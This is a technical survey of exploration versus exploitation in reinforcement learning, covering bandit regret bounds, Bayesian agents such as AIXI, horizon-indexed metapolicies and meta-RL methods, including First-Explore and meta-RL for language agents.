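Thompson sampling has a subtler weakness. The most informative action is sometimes one that the agent already knows to be inferior, an observation that Leike and colleagues credit to Lattimore and Szepesvári. A Thompson-sampling agent almost never takes such an action, because it isn't the best one in any environment the agent is likely to draw.

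### Is the prior at fault, or the lack of exploration?

Leike and Hutter argue that a Bayesian agent that discounts the future has to start exploiting as soon as possible, while it still relies heavily on its prior, so it never collects the data that would correct the prior's bias. They recommend adding exploration to the Bayesian policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the same recommendation and gives Thompson sampling as one method.

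But added exploration lowers the agent's expected reward by its own estimate. After the first failure on the risky arm, the agent loses at least 0.04 coins on average with each further try. In a dangerous environment, it may lose far more. Leike and Hutter say that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous, and they doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good goal. Cohen and colleagues, whose theorem is that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk outweighs the benefit.

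Participants in an online discussion of the dogmatic prior, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, argued over possible remedies. One was to find a better prior, since an agent with a good prior would explore the right amount without being forced to. Another was a period of pure learning, in which an operator makes the agent try various actions. One participant asked how the operator would know when the agent had explored enough, since the operator would then face the agent's original problem. Forced exploration also can't correct every false belief. If an agent's prior implies that wonderful things will happen once somebody blows up the sun, no safe training period will refute it.

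The remaining proposal was that every agent should explore at some minimum rate, whatever its prior. The main objection was a case in which two theories of physics fit all the evidence so far. An experiment could tell them apart, but it would destroy the universe if the first theory were true. Whether the agent should run it depends on how probable the first theory is, so no fixed rate of exploration can be right for all priors. The proposal's defender replied that a simple rate may be easier to choose well than a prior.

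The objection is a convincing case against exploring blindly, but it doesn't show that a good prior would produce the perfect agent. The dogmatic prior is clearly bad, and replacing it would let the agent try the other slot machine. But nothing is wrong with the uniform prior in the example of the risky arm, and Orseau's result holds for every prior over the computable environments. A better prior can make failures rarer and less severe, but eliminating them requires an agent that explores more than is optimal under its prior.

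### When there is always more to learn

In all these examples, rewards have an upper limit, so the benefit of further learning eventually becomes small. In *Exploration Unbound*, Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024) study a problem without such a limit, which they introduce with a student who guesses the digits of π. The student earns money for a correct sequence and loses it for a wrong one, and both amounts rise with the length of the sequence.

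The formal version replaces the digits with an endless secret list of whole numbers. Suppose each correct number doubles the agent's income and each guess at the next number has a 1 in 4 chance of being right. An agent that knows the first k numbers can earn 2ᵏ coins per step by repeating them. If it also guesses the next number, it earns twice as much when it is right and loses 2ᵏ coins when it is wrong. A guess therefore loses a quarter of the current income on average, but it has a 1 in 4 chance of doubling the income from then on.

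With a discount factor of 0.9 and a starting income of one coin per step, an agent that guesses for N steps and then only repeats what it knows can expect 8 × 1.125ᴺ + 2 coins:

| Steps of guessing before stopping | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 28 |
| 50 | about 2,900 |
| never stops | falls without limit |

Whenever the agent plans to stop, it would do better to stop one step later. But if it never stops guessing, it never collects, and it loses money on average at every step. Arumugam and colleagues prove both halves in general: in their environment, neither an agent that stops exploring nor one that always explores is optimal. (Total discounted reward can be infinite here, so they compare policies by which one stays ahead as the horizon grows.)

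Even with a correct prior and a discount factor, the agent has no best time to stop exploring, which removes the main attraction of the Bayesian answer. The agent has to keep mixing the two kinds of action. For example, if it guesses on a random half of its steps, its expected discounted reward grows without limit.

Arumugam and colleagues go further and state that for every finite horizon, the best policy explores and exploits with fixed, non-zero probabilities at each step. They conjecture that with the numbers used here, the probability of exploiting tends to one half as the horizon grows. Fixed probabilities can't be best if the agent can vary its behaviour over time, because a guess on the last step costs money and can't lead to any later gain. Working backwards from a known last step, without discounting, shows that the best policy for these numbers is to guess until about six steps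 remain and then only exploit. So an agent that knows its horizon should follow the learn-then-exploit plan, and endless exploration is needed only when there is no last step.

They also tested a small version of the π game in which the agent had to learn just the first two digits. A Thompson-sampling agent guessed only complete two-digit numbers, since only those could be the best action, and it needed up to 90 attempts. An agent that first aimed to learn one digit needed at most 20.

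## What would the agent have to know for the ideal program to work?

The ideal program works perfectly if each machine always pays the same amount. The missing line can then read `until no machine is untried`. After one pull of each machine, the agent knows both payoffs exactly, however small the difference, and can commit to the better machine without risk. The programmer only has to know that the payoffs never vary.

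This also works in an environment with many states, if the agent can see which state it is in, each action in a state always has the same result, and the agent can get from every state to every other. The line then reads `until no action is untried`. The agent doesn't need to know how many states there are, because once every action in every state it has found leads to a state it has already found, there are no more states to find.

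The absence of noise is not enough if payoffs can depend on what the agent did earlier, as with Lattimore and Hutter's hidden reward.

### Waiting for proof

With noisy payoffs, the agent can still be perfect if it will eventually see something that could happen only if its chosen machine were the best. This condition is also necessary, by the argument about swapped machines.

Suppose each machine pays a random amount, spread evenly over a range one coin wide. The programmer knows the width but not where either range begins. For example, the left machine might pay between 0.3 and 1.3 coins, and the right one between 0.2 and 1.2. The agent pulls both in turn until some payout from one machine exceeds some payout from the other by more than one coin. If the left machine has paid 1.28 and the right one 0.23, the left range must begin higher, because it begins at 0.28 or above and the right range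 begins at 0.23 or below.

This agent never commits to the wrong machine, and it stops exploring with probability one if the gap Δ isn't zero. It needs about 2/Δ pairs of pulls on average, which is about 20 for a gap of 0.1 and 2,000 for a gap of 0.001. No fixed length of exploration is always enough, because the conclusive payouts can always come later.

The guarantee holds only if the width is exact. If a machine malfunctions once in a million pulls and pays three coins too many, a large payout no longer proves anything. An agent can also get proof too late, as when it identifies its opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma by defecting.

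### Knowing what the best machine pays

Ordinary noise in the payouts prevents the agent from proving which machine is better, so it needs other knowledge. Suppose payouts are normally distributed with variance 1, and the better machine averages 0.6 coins and the worse one 0.4.

An agent that knows only the gap of 0.2 still has to explore forever. After thousands of pulls it may be almost certain that the left machine averages 0.6, but the right one could average 0.4 or 0.8, and the agent can't find out which by pulling the left one again. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) proves that in at least one of these two cases the regret is at least log(TΔ²/2)/(4Δ). This bound is about 12 coins over a million steps and 21 over a billion, and it grows without limit. It holds even if the left machine always pays the same amount and the agent knows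 that amount exactly.

If the agent also knows that the better machine averages 0.6, it can recognise that machine by its value. Someone with a bunch of keys does the same thing, stopping at the key that opens the door without trying the rest. Bubeck and colleagues' rule for two machines sets a threshold halfway between the two means, here at 0.5:

1. Pull each machine once.
2. If either average is above 0.5, pull the machine with the higher average.
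3. If neither is, pull each machine once more.
4. Go back to step 2.

If the agent settles on the worse machine by luck, that machine's average falls towards 0.4, below the threshold. The chance that its average is still above 0.5 after t pulls is at most exp(−tΔ²/8). Summed over all t, these chances come to at most 8/Δ², or 200. The same limit applies to the expected number of times the agent pulls the better machine while its average is below 0.5. On average, the agent therefore makes at most 401 wrong pulls, including the first, and loses at most about 80 coins, however long it plays.

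The agent therefore pulls only the better machine from some step onwards, with probability one. It still doesn't commit, because it keeps watching that machine's average payout and would go back to the other one if the average fell too low. Watching takes no extra pulls, since the agent collects these payouts anyway. An agent that stopped watching would have some chance of being stuck with the wrong machine.

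The agent doesn't have to know the gap exactly. Bubeck and colleagues also give a rule for an agent that knows the best mean and some positive number ε no larger than the gap. It sets the threshold ε/2 below the best mean, and when no average reaches it, the agent picks a machine at random, favouring those whose averages are closest to the best mean. For two machines, the regret is at most

Δ + (32/Δ)·log(5/ε).

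With a gap of 0.2 and an ε of 0.01, this is about 1,000 coins. If the agent used ε in place of the gap in the rule for two machines, the bound would be about 16,000.

Knowing the best mean is enough to keep regret bounded, even without ε. Bubeck and colleagues claimed that regret could still grow like log T in this case, but later published a correction saying that their proof was wrong. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) gives a rule that keeps regret bounded. A machine remains a candidate as long as its average is less than √(4·log(N)/N) below the best mean, where N is the number of times the agent has pulled it. This margin shrinks as N grows, so a worse machine eventually drops out whatever the gap is, but it shrinks slowly enough that the best machine is rarely excluded. For a gap of 0.2, the bound on regret is about 800 coins.

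*A Unified Approach to Translate Classical Bandit Algorithms* (2018) gives a more general condition for problems in which the agent knows how the arms' means are related. The condition concerns the environments on the agent's list in which the arm that is actually best has its true mean. If another arm is better in any of these environments, the agent has to keep checking that arm, and regret grows like log T. Otherwise, playing the best arm is enough to confirm that it is best, and regret can stay bounded.

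For example, suppose the agent knows that the two machines' chances of paying a coin add up to 100 percent. If the left machine pays on 60 percent of pulls, the right one pays on 40 percent. Pulling either machine then gives the same information about both, so the agent never has to explore and can always choose the machine that currently looks better. It loses at most about 10 coins in its whole life.

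### A different policy for each horizon

The strongest reply to the impossibility results changes what the programmer has to deliver. Instead of one policy that is right for all time, the programmer writes a family of policies, one for each horizon or discount factor. Vanessa Kosoy uses this idea to define learnability in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A *metapolicy* is a family of policies π_t, where a larger t means that the agent gives more weight to the distant future. Let U_t be the agent's expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and U_t\* the highest that any policy could achieve. The metapolicy learns a class of environments if, in every environment of the class,

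U_t\* − U_t(π_t) → 0 as t → ∞.

A class is learnable if some metapolicy learns it.

For the slot machines, the fixed-length agents tuned to a known horizon form such a family. Each one explores for a number of steps of order T^(2/3) and then exploits. Its loss per step is of order T^(−1/3), so, up to a constant, it is 0.1 for a thousand steps and 0.01 for a million. With normal payouts and the lengths worked out earlier, the figures are:

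| Horizon | Pulls of each machine | Limit on average loss per step | Chance of error, gap 0.1 | Chance of error, gap 0.01 | Chance of error, gap 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 0.073 | 36% | 49% | 50% |
| 1 million | 2,430 | 0.0073 | 0.02% | 36% | 49% |
| 1 billion | 243,000 | 0.00073 | almost 0 | 0.02% | 36% |

For any given gap, an agent with a long enough horizon almost always chooses the better machine. But each agent in the table has a gap at which it chooses the worse machine about half the time, and an agent that runs past its horizon keeps the machine it chose.

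A family of agents, one for each horizon, can handle even Lattimore and Hutter's hidden reward for 29 downs in a row, which no single deterministic policy can. The agent with horizon T goes up for √T steps, then down 29 times, and returns to going up unless the last down pays. With a horizon of 10,000, it tries going down after 100 steps. If there is no hidden reward, it loses 14.5 coins by trying. If the reward becomes available by step 100, the agent finds it. If the reward becomes available only at step 101, the agent misses it and loses almost half a coin per step, but agents with slightly longer horizons find it. The loss per step therefore shrinks to zero as the horizon grows, no matter when the reward appears.

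Kosoy proves that if every finite subset of a countable list of environments is learnable, then the whole list is learnable. This works because agents with longer horizons can prepare for more of the list.

This standard is easier to meet than low regret for a single policy, even when the agent has nothing to learn. Suppose an agent can train for m steps with no reward and then receive 1 − 1/m per step forever, but can't return to training once the rewards start. An agent that knows its horizon T can train for about √T steps, and its average reward approaches 1 as T grows. A single policy has to fix m without knowing T. If it trains for 100 steps, its average reward can never exceed 0.99, and if it trains forever, it gets no reward. Kosoy points out that a single known environment is always learnable, although there may be no one policy whose regret grows more slowly than time.

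The reply makes sense of the original intuition that a long life makes the reward lost to learning negligible. An agent that knows its horizon can learn first, then exploit what it has learned, and get nearly all the available reward. The programmer must supply the horizon, and the resulting agent is nearly optimal over it but is not certain to be right from some point on.

Families don't help with traps that the agent can't recognise beforehand, as in the earlier example of choosing left or right on the first move, because a longer horizon doesn't reduce the loss per step. Kosoy's remedy is to let the agent hand over any decision to an advisor who already knows the environment. The advisor may make mistakes, but must become more careful as the horizon grows, so that the chance of leading the agent into a trap shrinks to zero. A reader commenting on Kosoy's proof calculates that the agent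 consults the advisor on at most about t^(2/3) steps, which is 10,000 if t is a million. Kosoy concedes that it is unrealistic to assume the advisor knows the environment, but argues that some such assumption is unavoidable because prior knowledge limits how much reward anyone can guarantee.

A known horizon can also change the order in which an agent explores. Loxley (2025), in *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration*, studies agents whose only goal is to gather information in a limited number of steps. The best policies avoid traps early and enter them later, when fewer steps remain. In an example with two states and 20 steps, the agent takes the safe action for six steps, then on the seventh takes the action that leads to the trap. But Loxley's method finds this timing by simulating many runs, so it needs a simulator in which falling into a trap does no harm.

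### Learning the length from similar tasks

The programmer may know none of these numbers but have many similar tasks on which the agent can practise. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, an agent trains on many environments so that it can adapt quickly to a new one by remembering earlier attempts, or *episodes*. The usual methods train a single policy to maximise total reward over all episodes.

Norman and Clune (2024), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that training an agent to maximize total reward can fail when exploring means giving up immediate reward. An untrained agent can't yet use what it discovers, so exploring only lowers its total. It therefore learns not to explore, and without exploring it never learns to exploit.

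Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploiting policy learns to earn as much as possible in its next episode, given the records of earlier episodes. The exploring policy gets credit when its episode helps the exploiting policy do better afterwards, whatever the exploring episode earned. Norman and Clune choose the length of exploration only after training. They take fresh environments from the same collection, test different values of k by exploring for k episodes and exploiting for the rest, and keep the k with the highest average total reward. On a new task, the agent always switches to exploiting after k episodes.

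They compared First-Explore with three standard methods on tasks where exploration costs reward:

| Average total reward | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines, 100 pulls | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – | 5.2 |
| Dark rooms with hidden treasure | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −5.5 |
| Mazes | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.23 |

In the slot-machine task, one machine always pays 0.5. The others average zero as a group, but some pay more than 0.5. Four of the five RL² agents learned to pull only the safe machine and earned exactly 50. First-Explore switched to exploitation after about ten pulls and earned slightly more than Thompson sampling (123.3) and an upper-confidence-bound agent (116.8). It had an advantage over those two because training had taught it what kinds of machines to expect.

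In the mazes, an agent loses reward if it fixes the number of exploratory episodes in advance. Each maze has three locations, and each location has a 30 percent chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives −1. The agent can collect from at most one location per episode, for four episodes. Rewards stay the same, so one visit reveals a location's value. Exploring once and then exploiting earns −0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.5 on average, and no other fixed number of exploratory episodes does better. But an agent that explores a second time only if the first location is bad earns 0.64, which is also Norman and Clune's figure for the best possible play. First-Explore's 0.47 is therefore close to 0.5, the limit for its design.

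Norman and Clune suggest that future agents could learn when to switch. They also warn that the exploring policy explores regardless of the harm it does, so a robot cook might endanger people while trying out a recipe. The chosen k is good only on average over the training collection. Like a prior, it can be wrong for an unusual environment, such as one where the machines' payoffs are much closer together.

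*Learning When to Switch* (2025) replaces the fixed switch with a learned one in mazes, but people still design both the exploring and the exploiting strategy. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, question whether the agent needs two policies. They trained one policy purely to maximise reward and found that it explored anyway if tasks repeated and it could remember earlier episodes. On a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for perfect knowledge, it scored 0.70 on three slot machines that stayed the same for 30 episodes on average, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling. When the machines changed after every episode, it scored about 0.04. This doesn't contradict Norman and Clune's finding, because Rentschler and Roberts trained their agent on records of random actions, so it saw the results of exploration whether or not it had learned to explore.

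Researchers have since applied similar training to language models that act as agents. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, let a single policy attempt each task up to three times. A discount factor sets how much later attempts count, and the more they count, the more the agent explores in the first. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, success rates rose by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also reports that exploration emerges when training rewards several episodes together, and that agents try new routes through a maze after they fail.

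Two papers from March 2026 stay closer to First-Explore's idea that exploration shouldn't have to produce reward immediately. *MAGE* (2026) uses the reward from the final episode to train agents that face opponents. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) can mark some episodes as exploration and give them no reward of their own, so that training uses only the reward from the exploiting episodes. In its experiments, this helped on a task that required many rounds of searching.
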